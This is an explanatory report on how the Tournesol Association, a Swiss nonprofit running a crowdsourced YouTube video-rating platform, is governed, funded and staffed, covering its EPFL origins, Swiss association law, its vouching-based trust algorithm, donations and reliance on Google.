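# How the Tournesol association is governed, funded and staffed

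## From a group of EPFL researchers to a separate association

Tournesol is an open-source platform on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. It consists of a website, a browser extension and the algorithms behind them. A Swiss nonprofit, the Tournesol Association, supports it. Contributors, who need an account, pick two videos and move a slider towards the one that YouTube should recommend more often. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading" and "layman-friendly". An algorithm uses these comparisons to work out each contributor's score for each video, then merges the individual scores into a public one. The website ranks its recommendations by the public scores, and the extension shows them on YouTube's own pages. To limit the influence of fake accounts, Tournesol gives more weight to contributors who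 have an email address at a domain it trusts, or whom other contributors vouch for as real people with a single account. In *Tournesol*, Beylerian, Colbois and colleagues (2022) reported that by October 2022 the platform had over 3,000 contributors, 50,000 comparisons and 10,000 videos, and that one modest server did all the processing.

The founders wanted an alternative to YouTube's recommender, which the company tunes to keep people watching. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), the white paper that set out the project, cited an estimate that recommendations drove 70% of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day in 2019. Its first author, Lê Nguyên Hoang, is an AI security researcher who also runs a science channel on YouTube, Science4All. In an email to the technology news site VentureBeat, he argued that algorithms built to maximize retention are "biased towards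 sensationalist, divisive, and angering content". The white paper also argues that anyone can poison an algorithm that learns from whatever people post online, so a safe one needs judgements from people with verified accounts. According to an early forum post, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, Hoang also thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level ability across the board) within about ten years. The post's author put the odds lower, and one reader replied that a company actually trying to build such a system would get there first. VentureBeat questioned the reliance on a crowd, since people with a cause are the most likely to sign up and vote. Hoang accepted that, but still preferred a crowd to a system built around ad views.

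### The founding, up to July 2021

Hoang told VentureBeat that Tournesol came out of five years of discussions with colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. The discussions began in about 2017 if he was counting back from the interview (the article includes a screenshot from March 8, 2022), or in about 2015 if he was counting back from the start of programming.

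The white paper's bibliography indicates what these researchers were working on. In 2017 El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Peva Blanchard and two co-authors published a method for training a machine learning model when some participants are adversaries. El-Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault both wrote EPFL doctoral theses on that kind of problem, in 2020 and 2021. Lucas Maystre's 2018 EPFL thesis dealt with learning from comparisons. Hoang and El-Mhamdi wrote a 2019 book, *Le fabuleux chantier*, on making AI robustly beneficial. Tournesol's first scoring algorithm combined the two technical lines of research. It inferred scores from comparisons and limited how much any one contributor could change a video's public score, however extreme that contributor's opinion.

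Hoang says that he and "a few friends" spent a year programming Tournesol in their spare time before they created the association in April 2021, which means they started around spring 2020. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project's current GitHub repository was created on March 23, 2021. If the programming did take a year, the earliest code was presumably kept elsewhere and moved to this repository a few weeks before the association was created.

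The website probably opened to contributors at about the same time. The forum post has no visible date, but its author wrote that the researchers had launched the site "last month", and described Google's trillion-parameter language model as recent. The white paper's bibliography dates the paper on that model to January 2021. At the time, the team was looking for programmers to work on the website and an Android app, and wanted students and academics to sign up with their institutional email addresses.

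The association was formed in April 2021. Hoang describes it as a nonprofit created "to support the platform". VentureBeat's summary reverses the order, saying that a team at EPFL launched a "Tournesol Foundation", which then set out to develop a voting system. Hoang's version is more reliable because he was there and the repository is older than the association. "Foundation" also looks like a mistake. In Swiss law, a foundation is a fund of assets dedicated to a purpose and has no members, whereas an association has members who vote. Hoang uses "association" in the same article, as he and his co-authors do in the papers that specify Tournesol's legal form.

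The white paper followed in July 2021, with statistics from May 27. It ends with a list of fourteen research problems and an appeal for money to hire developers.

### Who was at EPFL and who was not

Sixteen people signed the white paper. Their stated affiliations are the nearest thing to a public list of who was around at the start.

| Affiliation in July 2021 | Authors |
|---|---|
| EPFL and the association | Lê Nguyên Hoang, Dalia Papuc, Orfeas Liossatos, Anastasiia Kucherenko, Felix Grimberg, Sébastien Rouault |
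| The association alone | Louis Faucon, Aidan Jungo, Sergei Volodin, Isabela Constantin, Chris Vossen |
| The association and another institution | Mariame Tighanimine (CNAM-CNRS, France), Alexandre Maurer (UM6P, Morocco), Vlad Nitu (CNRS and INSA Lyon, France), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi (École Polytechnique, France) |
| Another institution alone | Ben Crulis (University of Tours, France) |

EPFL was the most common affiliation in the group, but ten of the sixteen people did not list it. The count slightly understates the school's influence, because El-Mhamdi had earned his doctorate there the year before. It may also overstate how many people EPFL employed, since students can list a university as their affiliation too.

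The table does not show who the founders were. Several profiles call Hoang a co-founder, but he did not name his "few friends" to VentureBeat, and the white paper has no list of founders. Some of the sixteen may have joined late or contributed only research. Anyone who wrote code in 2020 but did not work on the papers would be missing from the table.

### Four kinds of tie to EPFL

"An EPFL project" could mean that EPFL employed the people, that it supplied code, that its researchers wrote papers with the association's researchers, or that it signed or paid for something. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

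Employment is the easiest link to EPFL to document. An older SICT Doctoral School profile of Lê Nguyên Hoang describes him as a researcher in the security of AI algorithms and a computer science communicator at EPFL. Adrien Matissart, a Tournesol developer and co-author of the 2022 paper, describes himself on GitHub as a former research engineer in EPFL's distributed computing group. Neither profile suggests that EPFL paid its staff to build Tournesol, and Hoang's remark about spare time suggests that it did not, at least in the first year.

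The only evidence that EPFL contributed code is a sentence in VentureBeat, which reported that EPFL and two companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, had contributed to the open-source code. The article leaves out what EPFL wrote, when, and whether the school had assigned anyone to the job. The code could have come from an EPFL engineer working in the evenings or from a lab that lent an engineer for six months.

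Joint research has the best written record, which runs up to 2026. Much of this research addresses the problems that Hoang and colleagues listed in 2021. One was how to verify more contributors without letting in fake accounts. Beylerian and colleagues responded with an algorithm that spreads trust from people with trusted email addresses to those they vouch for. They proved that no contributor can use vouching to control more than four full accounts' worth of other people's trust. Six of the paper's seven authors listed the association as an affiliation, and only Bérangère Colbois listed EPFL. Only three of the seven (Hoang, Faucon and Jungo) had signed the white paper the year before.

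Another problem on the list was how to guess a contributor's opinion of videos they had never rated, for instance from the channel. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) studies a risk in doing this. In many systems, telling the algorithm that you prefer video A to video B can lower A's score. This happens when both videos share a feature and B has more of it, because the algorithm then gives the feature a lower value, which reduces A's score too. The paper proves that certain ways of describing videos, including grouping them by channel, avoid the problem. None of its four authors listed EPFL as an affiliation. Julien Fageot listed Tournesol, Gilles Bareilles Tournesol and the Czech Technical University in Prague, Hoang Tournesol and the company Calicarpa, and Peva Blanchard Kleis Technology.

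EPFL appears again among the affiliations in the most recent paper, *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, February 2026). Matthias Grossglauser listed EPFL, and Matteo Tacchi-Bénard listed the association and a laboratory in Grenoble. Oscar Villemaud listed both EPFL and the association, which is the clearest sign that people still work across the two bodies. The paper reopened a design choice from the platform's first months. The white paper had rejected ratings on a fixed scale, because the same mark can mean different things to different people, and used comparisons instead. *The Benefits of Diversity* presents a method for learning from both. In tests on synthetic data, a mix of ratings and comparisons beat either one alone for the same effort when the goal was to rank the best items correctly and the algorithm chose which of those items to compare.

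No contract, grant, free office or hosting arrangement between EPFL and the association appears in the white paper, in VentureBeat's article or in the profiles of the people involved. This is weak evidence that none existed, because a small arrangement between a university lab and a volunteer project could easily leave no public trace. Although Tournesol has been described as EPFL's, the documented links between them are all through individuals, apart from that one sentence about code. The documented links to the other universities in the author lists are also through individuals.

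EPFL does have a small privilege in Tournesol's software. Hoang and colleagues gave @epfl.ch as an example of a trusted email domain, alongside those of the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, so EPFL students and staff can get a verified account without anyone vouching for them. Tournesol's managers choose the trusted domains by hand. They accept domains where it would be hard to create many fake accounts, so a university qualifies without any agreement with Tournesol.

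### Hoang's departure and Calicarpa

Hoang appears to have left EPFL in 2022. VentureBeat called him an EPFL scientist in an article published no earlier than March 8 of that year, but the October 30 version of the Beylerian paper lists only the association and Calicarpa as his affiliations. The date could fall somewhat outside that window, since journalists reuse old descriptions and academics are slow to update their affiliations. An undated Polytechnique Insights profile, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, describes his time at EPFL in the past tense and calls him co-founder and president of Tournesol. It is very likely newer than the SICT Doctoral School's description of him, because it gives his YouTube channel over 220,000 subscribers rather than over 200,000.

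Several of the early group went on to Calicarpa. Swiss Cyber Storm's conference biography, *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*, lists Rouault as the firm's co-founder and chief technology officer, and describes its work as distributed software where information security and machine learning meet. The biography dates the founding to 2023, but Hoang was already using the name in October 2022. Perhaps the founders worked under it before they registered the company. Swiss commercial register data, reproduced in OnlineInfo.ch's *Calicarpa Sàrl* (2026), show an active limited liability company in Ecublens, in the same canton as Lausanne, with 21,000 francs of capital and an address care of El Mahdi El Mhamdi. These sources link three of the white paper's sixteen authors to the firm, although a care-of address does not show whether El-Mhamdi owns or manages it, even in part.

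Hoang's own position at Calicarpa is less certain. He listed both Calicarpa and Tournesol as affiliations again in June 2025, but only Tournesol in a February 2026 paper. He may have left the company or thought it irrelevant to that paper. The only source for his job title is DeepEnrich, an aggregator of personal profiles, which lists him as co-founder and chief executive. The profile is scraped and its date is unknown, so it is weak evidence. Among the other early contributors, Faucon and Jungo still gave the association as their only affiliation in 2022, though they may have had paid jobs elsewhere.

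Any business between Calicarpa and the association would matter because Hoang, as president of one and a senior figure in the other, could be on both sides of it. The company's registered purpose would allow such business, since it covers consulting, training, software development and events in fields that include AI and information security. No contract or payment between the two has come to light, and the known overlap consists of shared people and the two papers where Hoang listed both organisations. The register entry cannot show whether the two have done business, because it gives the company's purpose, address and capital but not its customers.

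## The statutes, the board and who decides what

The Tournesol Association's statutes, list of board members, minutes and annual reports have not been found, so its rules on membership, voting, conflicts of interest and dissolution are unknown, as are any changes to them since 2021. The documents may be on Tournesol's own website or wiki. In June 2024, its GitHub page listed only software, including the platform's code, a mobile app and an archived Twitter bot.

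A Swiss association outside the commercial register has no duty to publish any of this. If Tournesol is in the register, anyone can look up its statutes and the names of its board there. (The Swiss-Ukrainian "Association Tournesol" in Yverdon-les-Bains is an unrelated body.)

The 2021 white paper (Hoang et al.) lists "Tournesol Association, Switzerland" as an affiliation for fifteen of its sixteen authors. The association's seat is therefore very likely in Switzerland, but the affiliation does not include a town. Under Article 56 of the Swiss Civil Code, an association's seat is the place it is run from, unless its statutes name another. The ties to EPFL suggest Lausanne or somewhere near it, but that is only a guess.

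### What Swiss law settles and what it leaves open

If Tournesol has its seat in Switzerland, Articles 60 to 79 of the Swiss Civil Code apply. According to the Swiss government's *Creating an association, how and why?*, the country has nearly 100,000 associations, and an association needs only two founders. An association's purpose must be non-profit, but it can do business to pay for its work.

An association becomes a legal person as soon as its written statutes show an intention to exist as one. The statutes must state its purpose, resources and organisation. It needs no permission from the state, and it must enter the commercial register only in certain cases, such as when it runs a commercial operation or is large enough to need an external audit.

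The general assembly is the highest body. It decides everything that the statutes do not assign to someone else, while the board manages the association and represents it. Many of the Code's rules are only defaults. CAGI's *Modele Statuts* (2023), a template from a Geneva centre that helps international NGOs, comes with a reminder that each association must draft its own statutes to suit its needs. The middle column below therefore gives the legal rule, and Tournesol's own rule may differ wherever the last column shows that the law allows it.

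| Matter | Rule in the Civil Code | Can the statutes change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a meeting | The board calls it, and must do so if a fifth of the members ask (Art. 64) | They can lower the one-fifth bar but not raise it |
| Electing the board, admitting members | The assembly decides (Art. 65) | Yes |
| Dismissing the board | The assembly can do it at any time (Art. 65) | In part: dismissal for good cause always stays possible |
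| Votes in the assembly | One per member; a motion needs a majority of the members present (Art. 67) | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | Members cannot vote on a deal or dispute between the association and themselves, their spouse or a direct-line relative (Art. 68) | No |
| External audit | Compulsory above a size threshold (Art. 69b) | They can add an audit but not remove this one |
| Going to court | A member who did not agree to an unlawful decision has a month to challenge it (Art. 75) | No |
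| Debts | Only the association's own assets are at stake (Art. 75a) | Yes, they can make members liable |
| Dissolution | The assembly can decide it at any time (Art. 76) | They can ask for a larger majority |

An association needs a full external audit if it exceeds two of three figures for two years running: 10 million francs in assets, 20 million in turnover and 50 full-time staff. Tournesol, a volunteer project that runs on one modest server, is presumably far below these figures. Below the threshold, a member who is personally liable for the association's debts can still demand a lighter audit. The limit on liability for debts protects people only in their role as members, and board members remain personally liable for their own wrongful acts (Article 55).

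Suppose an association has 20 members and its statutes don't cover meetings or voting, so the Code's default rules apply. Four members, a fifth of the total, can force the board to call a meeting. The notice must state that replacing the board is on the agenda. If all 20 members come, 11 votes are enough to dismiss the board and elect a new one. If 12 come, 7 are enough. The Code sets no minimum attendance, so if only the four who asked for the meeting come, three of them can replace the board. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the rules require a majority of the members present, not of the votes cast.

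Nobody has published how many members Tournesol has. If it has few, a handful of people could gain or lose control of the association at a single meeting.

The Code does not mention a president, so any special power that goes with the title, such as a casting vote or the right to sign contracts alone, has to come from the statutes. Hoang is president, according to his Polytechnique Insights profile, but the title is little evidence of what he can decide without the rest of the board. In the assembly he would by default have one vote like everyone else.

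Article 68, the rule on conflicts of interest, covers a contract between the association and one of its members, but its wording does not mention a company that the member helps to run. This omission would matter if the association ever hired Calicarpa, the firm that Hoang and other early contributors joined. A conflict-of-interest clause in the statutes could settle who had to abstain, but it is not clear whether Tournesol has one.

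### Members, maintainers and contributors

All of this law concerns the association's money, its contracts and who runs it, not the use of its platform. The platform had over 7,000 contributors by August 2023, but nothing suggests that opening an account made any of them a member of the association with a vote in its assembly.

The maintainers, who sit between the members and the contributors, accept changes to the code and run the server. Their formal position is unclear. In the August 2023 revision of the Beylerian paper, Hoang and colleagues refer to "Tournesol's managers" and "the Tournesol team" without explaining who appoints them. The maintainers' practical powers are clearer in the case of *Solidago*, the toolbox of algorithms that the platform uses. According to its instructions, a new version goes out automatically once someone merges it into the main branch of the code, so anyone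 with the right to merge can publish a new version without further approval.

The board presumably has the legal right to instruct the maintainers on anything that belongs to the association, but the outcome of a dispute between them would in practice depend on who held the passwords to the server, the web address and the GitHub account. The two groups probably overlap, since the association's president is also the first author of the paper that sets out the algorithm's settings. That makes a dispute less likely, but the board may also provide less independent oversight of the maintainers as a result.

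### Who sets the weight of a vote

Contributors decide which videos to compare and how to judge them. How much their opinion counts depends on a trust score between 0 and 1. In Hoang and colleagues' 2023 version, contributors with an email address at a domain on the trusted list get a score of 0.8, while everyone else starts at zero and needs other people to vouch for them.

The algorithm calculates how much trust a vouch adds by multiplying the voucher's trust by 0.8, then dividing by five plus the number of people they vouch for. Suppose someone with a trust of 0.8 vouches for only one friend, who has a Gmail address. The friend receives 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.107. The friend would need eight such vouches to have more trust than someone with only an EPFL address.

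Hoang and colleagues also prove that a contributor has a trust score above zero only if a chain of vouches leads back to someone with a trusted email address. All trust therefore originates in a list that the managers control. If they removed a university, its staff and students would lose their 0.8, and the people they had vouched for would lose trust too.

VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* described certification as a requirement for users, but in the 2023 system, accounts with no trust can still influence a score. The algorithm gives low-trust voters extra weight on each video, and caps the total extra weight at 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who judged it. Suppose ten people with a trust of 0.8 and 100 accounts with none publicly judge the same video. The cap is 2.8, so each untrusted account gets 0.028 of a vote, about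 a twenty-ninth of what a trusted person gets. With only two untrusted accounts, all twelve voters would get 0.9 of a vote. The system therefore gives voters fairly equal weight unless many untrusted accounts judge the same video, which is when fake accounts become a danger.

Other settings matter as much as the trust scores. A private judgement has half the weight of a public one. To put everyone's scores on a common scale, the algorithm uses as its reference the 100 contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1 who have compared the most videos.

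A setting also determines how many people it takes to get a video recommended. A contributor with a full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1 before the algorithm converts it to the displayed scale, which runs from -100 to 100. Tournesol recommends only videos that reach 20 on that scale. Two contributors can get a video to 19.6, so it takes at least three. By the same formula, two would be enough if the limit were 0.2, and it would take five if the limit were 0.05. Hoang and colleagues expected that Tournesol might change this setting as the platform became more important.

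The maintainers have already changed how trust works. In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues described a system that certified an account once it had received enough vouches. The graded scores came later. Neither paper describes a vote among contributors on the change.

### How far "permissionless" goes

The 2023 paper's title includes the phrase "permissionless collaborative algorithmic governance". Hoang and colleagues call a system permissionless "if anyone can create an account". Tournesol meets that definition, and its voting rules are more open than the definition requires, since even an account that nobody vouches for has some influence.

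The word "governance" is more doubtful. The paper defines the problem as finding a function that turns the data from all the accounts into a score for every video, but the contributors who supply the data don't choose the function. They can change a video's score by comparing it with others, but the paper describes no way for them to change the weight of their votes, remove a domain from the list or overrule the maintainers on either. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, which says that finding a collaborative and secure way to govern the list of domains is left to future work.

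It is reasonable not to let contributors set the rules, because if accounts could vote on how much each account counts, an attacker with thousands of fake accounts could vote to give them more weight. Tournesol could weight such a vote by the existing trust scores, but then the people who are already trusted would decide who else should be. Some group has to make the first decisions, and a young platform probably can't avoid starting with its founders. Contributors could vote without much risk on choices that have little to do with fake accounts, such as the score a video needs before the site recommends it.

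The authors' other proposals would widen participation without settling this. One would let people delegate their votes to someone they trust. Another would give more weight to contributors from groups under-represented on the platform, because the authors suspect that its contributors are far from typical of the public. Either might make the scores more representative, but someone would still have to decide which groups were under-represented and by how much.

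A contributor who wanted a say in the rules could try to join the association and vote in its assembly, but by default the existing members decide whom to admit. A majority in the assembly would control the board, but its influence over the rules would still depend on how much control the board has over the maintainers.

### Public code and data as a check

Contributors do have an unusual amount of information. The list of trusted domains is public, and so was nearly all discussion of bugs and new features in 2021, according to the white paper. Anyone can download the public comparisons and the scores the algorithm computed. The white paper put the data under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets people reuse and adapt them if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. It also included a request not to use the data for targeting advertisements, but this was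 not a condition of the licence.

*Solidago*'s code is also open, under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3 or later, so outsiders can run, change and share it. It comes with experiments on synthetic data, including one on resilience, which anyone can rerun with different settings. The main platform's licence is less clear. The project describes that code as free and open source, but Ecosyste.ms lists the licence only as "other", which usually means that software failed to match the licence file to a standard text.

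A comparison is public only if the contributor has chosen to rate both videos publicly. Private comparisons still affect the scores, and Hoang and colleagues regard them as a vulnerability because outsiders cannot audit them. There is a good reason to allow them, since a contributor may fear retaliation for recommending a video that criticises a government or an employer. Hoang and colleagues report that the public data alone produce similar graphs of the score distribution. That is reassuring about the overall pattern, but a single video's score could still depend heavily on private comparisons.

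Contributors also have to trust that the central server runs the published code. Hoang and colleagues criticise TikTok for its "heating button", which let employees make any video go viral. Their own published procedure has no such button, but an outsider could not easily prove that the server had none. They suggest spreading the computation across contributors' machines, partly so that people could verify the results themselves.

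If the maintainers abused their position, unhappy contributors could take the code and the public data and start a rival. It would need little computing power, since Tournesol ran in 2023 on four processor cores with no graphics chip. Getting people to switch would be much harder. The rival would start without the private comparisons, the 7,000 people who were then seeing Tournesol's recommendations, or the roughly 2,000 new comparisons that came in each week. Its founders would also have to draw up their own list of trusted email domains.

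## Donations, volunteer work and independence from YouTube

Tournesol's one small server is presumably cheap to run, so the main resource the platform needs is the time of the people who write its code. In 2021 those people were volunteers. In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues thanked the "many individuals" who had contributed code and judgements without pay, and wrote that the association was looking for money to hire "top developers". They wanted the platform to be easier to use, more secure and able to handle more users.

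It is unclear whether the association ever hired anyone. The most likely employee is Adrien Matissart, who writes on his undated GitHub profile that he works on the governance of information with "the amazing team" at Tournesol, and lists EPFL as a past job. But he doesn't name a current employer, and he could be describing volunteer work. Julien Fageot gave Tournesol as his only affiliation in a 2025 paper, which could also mean he was paid. But Louis Faucon and Aidan Jungo did the same in 2021, when the association was still looking for money to pay developers.

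### Donations and grants

Tournesol has asked for donations, but the public record does not show any received. Its code repository has a funding file, and Ecosyste.ms listed the same three links from it in about May 2024 and in spring 2025: a project on the French crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank, a PayPal account and a donation page on Tournesol's own website. In May 2026, Tournesol also asked for "a small contribution" on its page in Mozilla's add-on store, where Firefox users get the extension.

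No target, total or number of backers for the KissKissBankBank project has turned up. Crowdfunding campaigns usually last weeks, but this link stayed in the file for at least ten months, so it may well have led to a campaign that was already over. No published accounts have turned up either, though Swiss law doesn't require a small association to publish any. In 2021, however, anyone could look up the server's statistics online.

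A single grant could pay a developer for a year or more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn choose projects to support, many of them on risks from AI. Some of these projects are close to Tournesol's work. In 2023 the fund recommended $178,000 for AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms, and in 2026 it recommended $238,000 for Goodheart Labs to work on AI-written community notes, which add context to misleading posts. Tournesol does not appear in the fund's public table of successful applicants, which runs from 2019 to the 2026 main round. It may have applied and failed, or never applied. It may also have had grants from someone else, such as a Swiss or French foundation.

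### Who does the work

Polyconseil and Kleis, the two companies that contributed code, did so through their "Tech for Good" programme, according to VentureBeat. Programmes with that name usually let employees spend working hours on projects with a social purpose, but there is no public record of how many hours these two firms gave, or when. The connection with Kleis lasted in some form until 2025, when Peva Blanchard of Kleis Technology co-wrote a research paper with Hoang and Fageot. Blanchard had already published with El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi in 2017, so the connection may reflect friendship between researchers more than company policy.

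The team has also tried to make it easier for outsiders to help. Tournesol's paper on *Solidago*, its scoring toolbox, describes six modules that the team kept fairly independent so that a volunteer can try to improve one step of the scoring without first learning the other five.

GitHub records who made each change to Tournesol's code, so the commit history could show how much the coding depends on one or two people. Nobody seems to have published a count of commits per contributor. Ecosyste.ms has a field for such statistics, but it was empty for Tournesol in 2025.

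There is a little more evidence about the non-coding work. In April 2021 the team created a separate repository to track non-technical issues. By August 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed nine open issues there, but the repository's files had not changed since about an hour after it was created. The discussion may have moved to Tournesol's wiki or its Discord server. Users have also taken on some of the promotion. The moderators of *Tournesol (English)*, a group on the discussion site Feddit for sharing and comparing videos, are users who stress that they are "not the actual tournesol organization".

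The largest group of unpaid workers is the contributors who compare videos. Hoang and colleagues reported that in May 2021, early in the project, a few contributors supplied most of the ratings, while the majority supplied very few. The algorithm limits how far any of the most active contributors can push a score, but it can't replace them if they stop.

### Activity from 2022 to 2026

The *Solidago* paper gives the platform's latest totals as over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Tournesol had already been using *Solidago* since September 2023. In August 2023, contributors were making about 2,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, the total would have grown from 50,000 in October 2022 to 190,000 in 70 weeks, so the figures may date from early 2024.

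Between October 2022 and the later count, the number of comparisons nearly quadrupled, but contributors spread them over three and a half times as many videos. The average score therefore rested on only slightly more evidence, as the number of comparisons per video rose from about 5 to about 5.4.

Figures for the browser extension are available up to June 2026. They come from Tournesol's pages in the Mozilla and Google stores and from the *Tournesol Extension* pages on three sites that track extensions: Firefox Stats, ChromeBoard and ExtScope.

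| Approximate date | Browser | Users | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Firefox | 2,647 | 3.3.1 | Firefox Stats |
| January 2025 | Firefox | 2,227 | 3.7.0 | Firefox Stats |
| April 2025 | Chrome | 4,000 | 3.8.2 | Tournesol |
| February 2026 | Chrome | 4,000+ | 3.11.0 | ChromeBoard |
| May 2026 | Firefox | 1,707 | 3.11.2 | Tournesol |
| June 2026 | Chrome | 3,000 | 3.11.0 | ExtScope |

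The number of Firefox users fell by about 36% in two and a half years, though some of them may have switched browsers and kept using Tournesol. ExtScope shows a 25% loss on Chrome in 30 days, but this fall is harder to interpret because the store gives its figures in round thousands. If Google rounds down, a drop from 4,010 users to 3,990 would also appear as a 25% loss.

Whoever maintains the extension released new versions every year from 2023 to 2026, even as its audience shrank. Work also continued on the main repository, which by March 2025 had 35 tags (the labels developers normally put on releases), or about one every six weeks since its creation. It had 151 open issues in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 140 the following March. GitHub's totals normally include proposed code changes as well as bugs and requests, so they only roughly measure unfinished work, but the backlog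 at least wasn't growing. No count of open issues or active developers for 2026 has turned up.

### Ownership and income

There is no sign that YouTube or its owner, Google, has any control over Tournesol. An association has no shares to buy, and none of the white paper's sixteen authors listed Google as an affiliation. Google's Chrome Web Store lists the Tournesol Association as the extension's publisher. However, the list of board members is missing, so a Google employee could in principle sit on the board without outsiders knowing.

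There is also no sign of income from YouTube or advertising. Tournesol has not identified itself in the Chrome store as a trader, the EU consumer law term for a business. This is consistent with an organisation that sells nothing, although developers make that declaration themselves. YouTube could use Tournesol's public data without paying because the licence is open. The nearest thing to a financial link is Hoang's own channel, Science4All. If it carries advertisements, YouTube pays a share of the revenue to him, not to the association.

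### Technical dependence on Google

Technically, Tournesol depends almost completely on Google. Its contributors compare videos hosted on YouTube, and a video's score is useless once YouTube or the creator takes the video down. In 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed Google's client library among the software the platform relies on, presumably to fetch titles and other details from YouTube. The browser extension needs permission to read and change YouTube's pages because it shows its recommendations there.

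Google could therefore harm Tournesol unintentionally. In 2021 the extension displayed a video's Tournesol score beside its like and dislike counts. That November YouTube stopped showing the number of dislikes. A change like this can force developers to rework an extension at short notice, and volunteers may not have time. Google also sets the technical rules for Chrome extensions and has phased out the older format, Manifest V2. The Firefox version of Tournesol still used V2 in 2023, but the Chrome version now uses its successor, V3.

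None of this is evidence that Google has tried to obstruct Tournesol. In April 2025 Google marked the extension as "Featured" in its Chrome store, a badge for extensions that meet its standards of design and technical quality. If Google did remove the extension, Firefox users could still get it from Mozilla. Roughly a third of the extension's users are on Firefox, far more than Firefox's share of web browsing, so Tournesol depends less on the Chrome store than most extensions do. The high share also fits the white paper's guess that tech-savvy people would be overrepresented among contributors.

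Tournesol has moved away from Google in small ways where it had a choice. Its GitHub page includes a setup for running Plausible, a program that counts website visitors, on its own server, which makes Google's equivalent unnecessary. The contact address on Tournesol's Chrome store page was a Gmail account in February 2024, but by April 2025 the association had replaced it with an address at its own domain.

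### Reaching viewers

Tournesol depends on YouTube most of all for influence. The extension has some 5,000 users across the two browsers, so it changes what only a tiny fraction of YouTube's audience sees. To reach everyone else, Tournesol would need YouTube or another large company to build the scores into its own recommendations. Hoang told VentureBeat that persuading such companies would be "a huge challenge", and that Tournesol first had to prove it could identify the best videos, which was difficult because it lacked data. Tournesol needs more contributors to convince YouTube, but those contributors would come from YouTube's audience. Nothing suggests that YouTube has used the scores so far.

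Some of Tournesol's contributors and donors may have come from Hoang's channel, which has over 220,000 subscribers. The 7,000 contributors of August 2023 would equal only about 3% of that number. He has probably mentioned Tournesol on the channel, but there are no figures for how many contributors or donors came from it. An account called "le_science4all", presumably his, was already rating videos in 2021.

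Recruiting this way can skew Tournesol's recommendations, because fans of one French-language science channel are likely to enjoy similar videos, perhaps including Hoang's own. Limiting each person's influence doesn't protect against several hundred people who share the same taste. VentureBeat's worry that people with a cause would be the first to sign up applies to fans too. A channel owner who runs a recommendation platform also has a personal interest in what it recommends, whether or not he acts on it.

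### Whether donations and volunteers are enough

The argument for relying on donations and volunteers is that Tournesol has no advertisers to please. Unlike YouTube, it earns nothing from views, so it can recommend a dull but important lecture without losing revenue. It also has no commercial reason to collect data about its users, and it has declared in the Chrome store that its extension does not collect or use their data. A large grant or a contract with a platform would not necessarily change this, but the association would then have a funder it could not risk displeasing.

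The usual objection to volunteer projects is that they develop slowly, and the evidence for this at Tournesol is mixed. Its regular releases count against the objection, as does its progress on one feature. In 2022, VentureBeat reported that Tournesol was working on a way to compare videos directly from YouTube. By February 2024, Tournesol was inviting users on its Chrome store page to compare the videos they had just watched.

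The neglect is more visible in how Tournesol deals with users. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues listed contributors' experiences as a research problem they were already investigating. When they replaced the scoring system two years later, they did not survey users about the change, and Tournesol could report only that several active users had liked it. In February 2024 a reviewer on the Chrome store wrote that the recommendations weren't appearing and that nobody had answered an email asking for help. A new version came out three days later, though it may have been unrelated to the complaint. One unanswered email proves little, but support is work that people don't do for fun, so volunteers may be more likely to neglect it.

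This makes the white paper's plan to hire developers look slightly misdirected. The code kept improving without any documented staff, while the number of comparisons per video hardly changed and the Firefox audience shrank. A paid developer would help if clumsy software kept people away. But if most people had never heard of Tournesol, or found comparing videos tedious, the money might do more good paying someone to recruit contributors and answer their questions.

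Either job would be hard to fund from small donations. If one employee in Lausanne costs 120,000 francs a year, including the employer's social contributions, the association would need 1,000 people to give 10 francs a month. That is about one in five of the extension's users, and a far smaller share usually donates to free software. A few large donors could fill the gap, but the employee could lose their job if one of them stopped giving.

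Tournesol's dependence on Hoang is probably a more serious risk than its lack of money. He is the association's president, the first author of the white paper and a co-author of much of the research since, and his YouTube channel is probably the association's best advertising. If he left, other people could maintain the code, but the association could no longer reach his subscribers through the channel.
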